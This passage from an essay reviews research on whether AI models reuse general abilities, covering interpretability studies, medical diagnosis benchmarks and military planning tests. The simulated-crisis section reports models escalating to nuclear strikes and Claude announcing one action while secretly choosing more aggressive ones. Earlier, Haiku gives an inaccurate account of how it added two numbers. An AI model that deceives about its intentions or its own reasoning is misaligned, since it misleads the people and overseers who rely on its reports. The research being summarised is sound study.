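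The best evidence of reuse comes from addition. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimated the approximate total along one path and found the last digit along another, where a feature for "6 + 9" led to an answer ending in 5. The same feature was active when Haiku read a table of astronomical measurements, in which an observation began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes, and when it completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced "6 + 9" with "9 + 9", Haiku changed the year to 1998.

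This mechanism is a common component in the causal sense, because changing it changes results outside arithmetic exercises. But it supplies only a fact about last digits. Lindsey and colleagues did not find out how Haiku recognises that a reference requires addition, and knowing which calculation a situation requires is a large part of what a doctor or an officer has to learn.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it showed a small fraction of what the model was doing. It doesn't explain how a model selects which earlier words to use, a process called attention. But it can also split one mechanism into several features that look unrelated, so models may reuse mechanisms more than the researchers could see.

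### Moving a procedure from one task to another

Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *AlgoTrace*, looked for "algorithmic primitives", minimal steps such as finding the nearest city. They recorded the internal states of Microsoft's Phi-4 while it planned short routes through a set of cities, solved logic problems, did competition mathematics and found paths through networks. They then sorted these states into 50 clusters and looked at what Phi-4 was writing when each one occurred. One cluster appeared when it chose the nearest city, and another when it checked its work.

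From each cluster they calculated a vector, a list of numbers v that they could add to the model's internal state h:

new state = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength of the added vector, and a negative α suppresses the step. Adding the "nearest city" vector raised the share of routes that Phi-4 built by choosing the nearest city by up to 56 percent, and adding the "generate a route" vector raised the number of different routes it tried by up to 144 percent. These are the largest effects across several layers and strengths, so a typical effect would be smaller.

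Some vectors also worked in a different task, without any training. With vectors from competition mathematics, such as one for planning the final answer, Phi-4 tried more routes and more often went to the nearest city. What the vectors transferred is less clear, because mathematics problems don't usually involve choosing the nearest city. Both changes are typical of Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of the model with extra training, so the vectors may have made Phi-4 more methodical in general. That would resemble the habits that reinforcement learning seems to bring out.

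Lippl and colleagues also combined primitives by adding their vectors. One vector made a model pick the last point on a path, and another made it pick the point with the higher reward. Adding the two let Meta's Llama-3-8B pick the path's end point with the highest reward, almost as well as when given worked examples. This failed in some other models. These tasks all have exact rules, so the experiments don't show whether a model has similar primitives for judging patients or opponents.

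### Modules trained on one field

In *Brainstacks*, Abu Ayyash (2026) trained separate modules for chat, code, mathematics, medicine and reasoning. Each module is a set of extra weights that can be added to Google's Gemma 3 12B without changing its original weights. For each of 33 medical prompts, a program then searched for the combination of modules that best predicted the reference answer. It selected chat and mathematics for 32 of them, although he had trained neither module on medical material. Abu Ayyash concludes that the modules carry "transferable cognitive primitives", such as working step by step, more than knowledge of a field.

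The evidence for this is weak. The 33 prompts came from short flashcards, while the medical module had been trained on exam questions, research abstracts and long chains of reasoning. A module scores well on this test if it predicts the wording of the answer, so the chat module may have won because its style was closer to a flashcard's. The full system scored 3 points higher than plain Gemma on one medical benchmark and 3.5 points lower on another. Each benchmark had 200 questions, so the margin of error was about 7 points.

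A second experiment in *Brainstacks* fits a different interpretation. Abu Ayyash started with a model trained only on children's stories and added new modules for medicine, code and mathematics. This time the medical module clearly improved predictions on medical prompts, and the program that chose modules learned to pick the right one for each field. So a field's own module seems to matter when the underlying model has no knowledge of the field. Gemma had presumably been trained on plenty of medical text and only needed help using it. With the code module, the children's-story model produced nonsense laid out like a computer program, which suggests that the module had learned what code looks like but not how to program.

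### How much machinery tasks share

Larger studies measure how many parts of a model different tasks share. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They compared pairs of nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, to find the 0.1 percent of neurons that mattered most to each task.

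The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of neurons on both tasks' lists by the number on either list. The overlap averaged 12.9 percent for tasks of the same kind and 3.0 percent for tasks of different kinds. If each list had 1,000 neurons, two tasks of the same kind would share about 229 and two of different kinds about 58. Two random lists would share about one, so even tasks of different kinds use some of the same neurons.

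Han and colleagues then disrupted the neurons for one task and measured the effect on others:

| Disrupted neurons | Drop in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Drop on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is evidence against a single reasoning mechanism behind all three professions. The code analyst relies mostly on formal reasoning, while the officer also needs physical reasoning about the river and social reasoning about the defender. But the tasks were short questions that required little planning. The method also gives a score of zero to any neuron that is equally active in both versions of a problem, so it would miss a general mechanism that did the same thing in both.

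How much different tasks overlap inside a model also depends on the size of the parts being compared. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When they treated whole blocks of neurons as single parts, different tasks used mostly the same ones. Removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing its own, with an average difference of 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they had identified the circuits. When they looked at individual neurons, only closely related tasks overlapped.

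Li and Subramani's results also give reason for caution about the methods used to identify circuits. Their two methods picked out sets of large parts that overlapped by only 23 percent for the same task. With one of the methods, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56 percent. The important neurons also varied between examples of the same task. Typically, only about 4 percent of the important neurons in one example were also important in at least half of the others.

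Other studies have looked at attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier words. *Weight Patching* (2026) examined how Llama models follow six kinds of instruction. The models went through the same general stages each time, but only a negligible fraction of the most important heads and neurons were shared across all or most of the tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that similar tasks share many heads, but notes that a shared head often produces different outputs in different tasks. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) compares the models to the brain, where the same regions take part in many tasks but work together differently in each. Overlap is therefore weak evidence of a common component unless the shared part also does the same job in each task, as the "6 + 9" feature does.

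### Habits in written reasoning

Researchers can also study the reasoning that models write out before they answer. It is easier to read than neurons but can be misleading. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one instead of the two paths it had used. Still, written reasoning can affect the answer, because the text a model has already written becomes part of the input for what it writes next.

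In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied four habits: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. They gave two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, the same reinforcement learning on the number game Countdown. Qwen reached about 60 percent accuracy and Llama about 30 percent. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check and backtrack, while Llama hardly did either.

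The researchers then showed Llama examples of the habits before training it, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well, as long as they showed the habits. Meaningless filler of the same length didn't help, so the benefit didn't come from writing more. These results are good evidence that a few general habits can determine how much a model learns from practice.

However, when Llama was trained on examples of all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards, the two that most resemble planning. A player can win Countdown by trying combinations until one works, so the game may not reward planning. Gandhi and colleagues expect other habits to matter in other tasks, such as coding.

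In a much broader study, *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) looked for 28 "cognitive elements" in 192,000 pieces of reasoning from 18 models and 1,346 from people thinking aloud. The models showed nearly every element but used them differently from people. They most often began building a solution before working out what the problem was. Successful reasoning, in both people and models, began by identifying the important features and constraints, much as Klein's fire commanders began by recognising the situation. The models' mistakes are harder to spot because their reasoning tended to stay coherent when they went wrong, whereas people's tended to become incoherent.

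### Smaller than the named components

Pattern recognition is one of the 28 elements, while planning is split across several, including managing goals, breaking a problem into parts and working backwards. "Strategy selection" is also on the list, but it means choosing how to reason about a problem, not choosing aims or outwitting an opponent.

The evidence from inside the models is similar. The preeclampsia features are a clear case of pattern recognition and the rhyme is one of planning, but nobody has shown that either mechanism does anything outside medicine or verse. The "6 + 9" feature and the habit of checking are more widely useful, but neither amounts to planning or strategy. The tools may partly explain these results, because they are designed to find small, distinct parts and could miss a planning mechanism spread across millions of neurons. The models in these studies are also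 smaller or older than the best current ones.

If the reusable parts are this small, the argument's third step is true of them but explains less than it seems to. As in the training experiments on combining skills, a model must also be able to select and order the parts, and researchers have found little evidence inside the models of a general ability to do that.

Li and colleagues tested something close to this by telling models which steps to take in which order. For a dilemma, a model first had to identify the conflicting values, then list ways to resolve the conflict, then work out where each would lead. The strongest models gained 18.8 percentage points on dilemmas and 9.7 on loosely defined problems in general, while weaker models got worse. So the strongest models could carry out the steps but didn't always choose them unprompted. The researchers found the order by studying successful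 attempts at the same kinds of problem. A field that is new to AI may have no such attempts to study.

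## Medical diagnosis and treatment

Medicine is so well documented that good results there don't favour either explanation of AI's breadth, but it is useful for comparing the components. A doctor has to recognise what is probably wrong, plan tests to find out, and choose a treatment while still unsure. If all three tasks relied on one general ability, a model that recognised diseases better than doctors should also plan tests and weigh evidence well.

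### Recognising a disease

A traditional test of pattern recognition in medicine uses the case conferences of the New England Journal of Medicine, in which an expert works through a puzzling real case. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave 143 of these cases to o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78 percent of cases, and its first suggestion was correct in 52 percent.

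Some of these cases may have been in the model's training data. The model did slightly better on cases published before its pretraining data ended (79.8 percent) than on later ones (73.5 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, but judging from these percentages, only 34 cases were later ones, too few to rule out that memory helped.

The study's other main test avoids most of this problem because it used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. The full version of o1 and two experienced doctors suggested diagnoses from the written record at three points in each patient's stay. Two other doctors graded the suggestions and could rarely tell which came from o1.

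| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

On arrival, o1's suggestions included the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 51 patients, compared with 42 for the better doctor. By admission, the difference had narrowed, with 62 patients for o1 and 60 for the doctor. Wide reading may help most when there is little information to narrow down the possibilities.

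o1-preview did not clearly outperform doctors on every test. In a set of teaching cases, it was not significantly better at listing the dangerous diagnoses that must not be missed. On six unpublished cases, it scored 97 percent and doctors using their usual reference works scored 74 percent, but with so few cases the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Another 2026 study, Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, seems to contradict these results. It found that 21 models did well at naming the final diagnosis when they had full information, but badly at listing possible diagnoses when they had little. According to 2 Minute Medicine, every model failed more than 80 percent of the questions that asked for such a list. However, the study counted any answer that was not fully correct as a failure, while Brodeur and colleagues gave credit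 if the right disease was anywhere on the list. A model could therefore fail a question in the Mass General Brigham study with an incomplete list that was still better than a doctor's.

The models' success at recognition fits the coverage explanation very well. Doctors' results vary widely from case to case, partly because no doctor knows every specialty. A model trained on text from all of them has fewer gaps in its knowledge.

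### Removing the right answer

Exam scores can overstate what a model recognises. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and replaced the right option, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed that "none" was now correct in 68 of them. A model that works out the answer from the patient's symptoms should notice that the answer is missing, whereas one that looks for the best match among the options will pick a wrong one.

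| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The first two are reasoning models, and their scores fell least. The other models' high scores apparently depended a good deal on having the right answer among the options. This doesn't show that they can't reason about patients, because exam writers rarely make "none of the above" the right answer, and a model may have learned to avoid it. Rejecting every option is also harder than spotting a good one. Bedi and colleagues didn't give the altered questions to any doctors, whose scores might also have fallen.

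Models from 2026 still make this mistake, but less often. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) removed the right option from 100 questions of the same kind. Claude Opus 4.8 then chose a wrong option 18 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 12 percent, Grok 4.3 11 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 6 percent. These models had got 4 to 8 percent of the original questions wrong, so their accuracy fell by only 2 to 10 points.

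Those numbers may overstate the models' ability, because the prompt made the test easier by hinting that the answer might be missing. They may also understate it, because some of the "wrong" choices may be defensible. Afrasyab doesn't describe checking each altered question, and the clinician in the earlier study had accepted only 68 out of 100. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the same models chose a wrong option 25 to 41 percent of the time.

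*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) found the same weakness in mathematics. When no option was valid, GPT-5-mini still picked one about 14 percent of the time, even though its instructions allowed for this case and penalised wrong choices. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano did so 52 percent of the time. This is a point in favour of shared mechanisms, though here the two fields share a weakness rather than an ability. Davies's idea of common deficits suggests that training a model to avoid this error in mathematics might well make it safer in medicine.

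A stricter test removes all the answer options. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models 2,576 exam questions, and average accuracy fell from 82.3 percent with options to 50.9 percent without. The lower score may understate the models' ability, since a question written for four options can have several reasonable answers without them. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* found a much smaller difference for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 90.7 percent with options and 88.9 percent without. Its graders classed most of Gemini's errors as clinically reasonable answers.

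Nananukul and Kejriwal also looked for memorised questions by showing each model only the options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. They could have inferred some of these from unusual options, so a quarter is probably too high an estimate of what they remembered. Every model was more accurate on questions it could reconstruct, by an average of 7.4 points, so memory helps. It doesn't account for most of the score, though, because most of each model's right answers were to questions it could not reconstruct.

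### Planning the tests

In an exam question, somebody has already interviewed the patient and ordered the right tests. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft study, made the diagnostician do this work. They turned 304 of the journal's cases into an exercise that starts with two or three sentences about the patient:

1. The diagnostician asks questions, orders specific tests or commits to a diagnosis.
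2. A "gatekeeper", a language model that has the full case, gives only the findings that the question or test would produce. It refuses vague requests, and if the published case doesn't mention a test, it invents a plausible result.
3. Each round of questions counts as a visit to a doctor and costs $300. Tests cost what a large US health system charged for them in 2023.
4. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

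A diagnostician who asks some questions, orders a $1,000 scan and then asks more questions has therefore spent $1,600. These charges discourage ordering every available test and waiting for one to come back positive.

| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
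| o3 as a panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel is a single model playing five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of the most likely diseases, one chooses tests that would best distinguish between them, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to waste, and one checks the others' work for consistency.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked whether he had swallowed any sanitiser, and confirmed the diagnosis with a blood test, at a total cost of $795.

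The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. All 21 were generalists, while in practice many of these patients would see a specialist. They could not use search engines, language models or any other outside help, because the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. They spent about 12 minutes on each case. But the best of them got only 41 percent right, so the restrictions seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

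The costs are better evidence of planning ability than the accuracy is, because a model can make up for poor planning by ordering many tests and recognising the disease in the results. Plain o3 spent heavily, but it had been prompted to order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of money. With the panel's instructions and a budget, the same model did slightly better for less than a third of the cost. It evidently could plan economically but didn't do so unprompted. Li and colleagues found something similar when they told models which reasoning steps to take.

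The panel's instructions also helped models from other companies, by 11 points on average. This somewhat supports the argument's fourth step, since doctors described a way of working in a few paragraphs and very different models could use it. But the instructions contained hardly any medical knowledge, which the models already had.

The exercise also includes no healthy patients. Every case turns out to be a serious and usually rare disease, so a system that always suspects one is never penalised for a false alarm. Most people who visit a doctor with a headache don't have a brain tumour, and a good plan for them may be to order no tests.

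### Weighing uncertain evidence

Doctors often have to treat before they are sure. Suppose a treatment brings benefit B to a patient who has the disease and does harm H to one who doesn't, and the chance of disease is p. Treating is better than waiting when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (B + H).

A doctor should treat at any chance above 20 percent if the benefit is four times the harm, but only above 80 percent if the harm is four times the benefit. A model that estimates a 60 percent chance as 90 percent would still be right to recommend treatment in the first case, but in the second it would recommend a treatment the patient should not have.

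Medical schools test this kind of judgement with script concordance questions, in which students judge how a new fact changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the value of a treatment. For example, a doctor suspects a heart attack and then learns that the pain gets worse when the patient breathes in. The student rates the effect on the diagnosis from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The score reflects agreement with a panel of experts (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*). In the usual method, if six of ten experts choose −1, three choose −2 and one chooses 0, an answer of −1 earns a full point, −2 earns half a point and 0 earns a sixth.

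PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians* summarises a 2025 NEJM AI study by Liam McCoy and colleagues that put 750 such questions to ten models. The study compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 doctors in specialist training and 300 fully qualified specialists. OpenAI's o3 did best with 67.8 percent, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9, o1-preview with 58.2, DeepSeek-R1 with 55.5 and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 52.1. The reasoning models did at least as well as students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior trainees or specialists.

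Experts disagree with one another and so don't get full marks on this kind of test either, which is why 67.8 percent shouldn't be read as a mediocre exam mark. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports average scores of 52 for students, 71 for trainees and 77 for specialists on a test of this type for cancer radiotherapy. The questions were different, so these averages are only a rough guide to the scale.

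The models' main fault was overconfidence. They chose the ends of the scale too often, and The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that they treated irrelevant details as important about 90 percent of the time. A model trained on thousands of exam questions may have learned that every detail matters.

These scores are hard to explain if a single ability underlies a doctor's work. The model o1-preview was far better than GPT-4 at diagnosing the journal's cases, yet here it scored below GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. When Bedi and colleagues removed the right answers, DeepSeek-R1's score fell least and GPT-4o's fell much more, but GPT-4o was 8 points ahead on script concordance. These models are few and now old, but among them better recognition clearly didn't come with better judgement.

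A model can agree with a panel and still be wrong. Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview to estimate the chances of disease before and after a test result in five cases, and compared its answers with estimates from published research. o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4, while the estimates of 553 doctors, nurses and physician assistants varied much more widely. Models that look overconfident beside an expert panel may still give more consistent estimates than ordinary practitioners.

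Newer models still sometimes commit to an answer too early. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and checked whether models noticed that something was missing. According to AI judges from rival companies, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a confident answer anyway in 8 percent of conversations, Grok 4.3 in 21 percent, GPT-5.5 in 30 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33 percent. The true rates may be higher, because human clinicians who graded a sample were mostly stricter than the AI judges. But the deletions were crude and left some messages answerable.

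In choosing treatments, o1-preview scored 89 percent on five cases that asked what to do next, while doctors using their usual reference works had scored 34 percent in an earlier study. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that the 55-point gap can't be attributed cleanly to the model's superiority because the doctors' scores came from a different study, and criticises marking schemes that reward long lists. A model can collect most of the points by listing every sensible action, whereas a busy doctor writes down the two or three that matter. The marks are also poor evidence of whether a model can settle which risks a particular patient would rather take, which is the most strategic part of the decision.

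### General models and medical models

If AI systems reuse general abilities and need only the facts of a field, a strong general model should match one trained specially for medicine. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests on exam questions, the best general model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus, did slightly better than MedGemma, Google's family of medical models. Qwen scored 88.3 percent, and the larger version of MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, scored 84.7 percent.

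Medical training seems to make up for a model's smaller size. MedGemma's larger version beat two general models with 400 and 675 billion parameters. Among models with about 8 billion parameters, *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation* reports an average of 50.6 percent on four tests for the best medical model, compared with 44.7 percent for a general Llama model. But such a lead doesn't last long. Qwen 3.5 35B, a general model released nine months after MedGemma and not much larger, scored 84.3 percent, practically the same as MedGemma.

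The two versions of MedGemma, a medical model, also lost more than any of the ten general models when the answer options were removed, dropping by 40.0 and 37.6 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options. On a newer set of cases, however, the smaller MedGemma's loss was about average. In *ROUNDS* (2026), two other medical models lost 40 and 42 points on a set of skin cases. Some of the medical models' apparent expertise may come from practice at medical exams.

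The argument's prediction holds, but the coverage explanation predicts the same result, because "general" models were trained on an enormous amount of medical text. Training on text may not be enough for every task, though, since the small model in *MEDCALC-R1* got no drug doses right until it was trained to do medical calculations.

### Patients instead of case reports

*Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* came closer to ordinary practice by following 120 patients at a lung clinic and giving models their clinical data and chest X-rays. ChatGPT-5.2's diagnosis matched the final reference diagnosis for 65 percent of patients, Microsoft Copilot's for 63 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's for 48 percent. The clinic doctors' primary diagnosis matched it for 91 percent.

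This is the opposite of the result from the Boston emergency department, possibly because the conditions differed. The Boston doctors who were compared with o1 had only the written record, which suits a language model, while those in the lung clinic had presumably met the patients. The lung clinic study also used a doctor's diagnosis as the reference, which would favour the doctors. It was observational and measured agreement between diagnoses, not whether patients recovered faster.

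Giving doctors a model to consult doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In the earlier studies that Brodeur and colleagues used for comparison, doctors with GPT-4 scored 41 percent on the treatment cases, about the same as GPT-4 alone (42 percent). Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, thinks this may show doctors deferring to the model. The diagnostic cases suggest the opposite, that doctors often ignored good advice. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on those cases, but doctors who could consult it scored only 76 percent, barely more than the 74 percent scored by doctors without it.

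These tests leave out much of a doctor's work, such as pressing on the abdomen, listening to the lungs and noticing that the patient is more frightened than the notes suggest. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that their study left out everything doctors see and hear, and that emergency decisions are often less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs treatment now and where to send them.

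Taking a history is also harder than questioning a gatekeeper, which answers truthfully and in clinical language. As soon as the panel asked, it learned that the man had drunk hand sanitiser. A real patient might deny it or not remember. To get the truth, a doctor needs the patient's trust and has to realise that the first answer may be false.

People also remain responsible for medical decisions. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that a consumer chatbot has no regulatory status and no liability when it is wrong. A doctor who harms a patient by following its advice has to answer for the decision, and may reasonably want to examine the patient first.

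## Military strategy

Military planning tests strategy more directly than medicine does, because it involves an opponent and a choice of objectives. But it is much harder to tell whether a military plan was good.

### From an order to a plan

Armies differ in their procedures, but planning usually involves four kinds of work, which the river crossing can illustrate:

| Step | In the river crossing | Most similar AI test |
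|---|---|---|
| Reading the situation | Working out from orders and reports what the brigade must do, what it may not do and what nobody knows yet | Questions about long sets of documents |
| Generating courses of action | Finding several workable combinations of site, boats, smoke and bridge | Block stacking and other planning problems |
| Testing them against the opponent | Playing out where the defender's tanks would go in each case | Chess, poker and negotiation |
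| Choosing aims | Deciding whether the far bank is worth the likely losses | None with right answers |

US doctrine calls reading the situation "mission analysis". The staff lists the tasks its orders state or imply, along with its constraints, known facts and necessary assumptions, then restates the mission in one sentence. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty AI models on this step. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 items for grading the models' analyses. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right.

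In one crisis scenario, US forces are protecting Cuban civilians and also have orders to prepare for regime change in case the president wants it. A good analysis should point out that the staff must keep the two missions separate, because mixing them would support the accusation that protecting civilians is a pretext for invasion. The experts classed this as a judgement that a planner has to infer. On average, the models met 33 percent of the requirements that had to be inferred, compared with 58 percent of those that a single document stated outright. They were worst at listing what the commander would need to know before later decisions (31 percent).

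No human staff took the test, so an officer might have done better or worse than 62 percent. The models also had only 3,000 words for up to 170 items. But they were weakest at anticipating decisions even in analyses well under the limit, so lack of space doesn't explain that weakness.

### Courses of action in seconds

Generating courses of action is the step most like the planning problems on which AI does well. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a search. The program it describes produces thousands of alternatives for a battalion and uses field manuals to estimate how each would turn out against the opponent's forces. Such a program needs a measure of success, and choosing that measure is a strategic decision. *WARBENCH* (2026) warns that software built to maximise enemy casualties or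 captured territory may repeat the mistakes of attrition, as McNamara's body counts did.

The US Air Force compared software with people in its 2025 DASH experiments. In the second experiment, seven teams of developers had two weeks to build tools that choose the best weapon for a target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the tools answered in less than ten seconds, offered 30 times as many options as people working alone, and were about as accurate. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a less favorable account from a general, who said that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing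 the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

Both accounts could be true if people's plans often fail too, and the third experiment suggests that they do. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official article by Henley, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and only 48 percent of their options were workable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's options were workable.

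The difference is large, but it is between the best system and typical human performance, and Henley doesn't say who judged the options. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so the organisers added its effects by hand. Neither figure measures how well a plan would work against an enemy who responded to it.

The DASH results are good evidence that software can take over part of a planner's work, but weaker evidence for the shared-ability explanation, because developers built the tools for these tasks and had to decide which factors to include, much as people once prepared each problem for the General Problem Solver. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force researcher, who says a later experiment confirmed that the basic mental challenges of managing a battle are "domain-agnostic". But she was comparing air crews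 with space crews, who both have to sort through masses of data under time pressure. The similarity she describes is a common component in the descriptive sense, and it is between two closely related jobs.

### Simulated crises

Researchers have mostly studied AI strategy by having models play national leaders. The two best-known early studies, from 2024, used models that are now very old. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of a model each ran an invented nation for 14 simulated days. All five models tested escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and tended to build up their armed forces even when the game began without a conflict. A version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes models safer and more obedient chose nuclear strikes for about 7 percent of its actions, once giving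 the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." The ordinary version never chose a nuclear strike.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. When asked to write discussions among team members, the models wrote unnaturally harmonious ones. The models' decisions also did not change significantly when the researchers described all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. This is a serious failing in a strategist, who has to expect different people to behave differently.

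Newer models seem much better at this. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself. In every turn, both players went through the same steps:

1. Assess the situation and the opponent's credibility.
2. Forecast the opponent's next action.
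3. Announce an intention and secretly choose an action, which need not match.

The players chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. The simulation gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000, but the players saw only descriptions. The simulation then revealed both actions, and the side with the higher number generally gained territory.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
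|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions close to the announced intention | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Average error in forecasting the opponent, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |

Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low. In the middle of the scale, where players began to threaten each other with nuclear weapons, 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Nobody told the models to deceive, although having them announce one action and secretly choose another separately encouraged it. The models also described their opponents' habits fairly accurately. For instance, they noted that GPT-5.2 tended to threaten more than it carried out.

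Those habits could change. In one game with a 20-turn deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had not carried out its threats and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which the simulation's random accidents escalated into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 may not have planned this from the start, but Gemini had recognised a real pattern of restraint and did not predict that it would end as the deadline approached.

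In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice by accident and once because Gemini chose it. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

These findings are alarming, but a sensible player might well escalate under the same conditions, because the game rewarded escalation and the instructions discouraged concessions. The more aggressive side gained ground, and a threat against cities counted for much less until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so using one first was an advantage. Players were told in one scenario that allies would defect if the leader looked weak, and in another that failing to strike first meant certain destruction.

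The win rates are also less informative than they look. Claude won 8 of its 12 games against other models, but a player with even odds in every game would win at least that many about 19 percent of the time. Payne also can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios, because only some scenarios had deadlines.

Still, these models followed an opponent over many turns and adjusted their reputations, which is more than the 2024 studies found. This doesn't decide between the two explanations of AI's breadth, because the fictional states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and a large literature covers nuclear strategy in that period. Payne thinks the models' abilities probably come from their training on human writing, including works on strategy.

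### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, object that even an excellent predictor lacks the judgement that strategy requires. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Data describe what is happening, and prediction fills in what is missing, such as where the defender's tanks are or what they will do next. Judgement determines how much each outcome is worth, and action carries out the choice.

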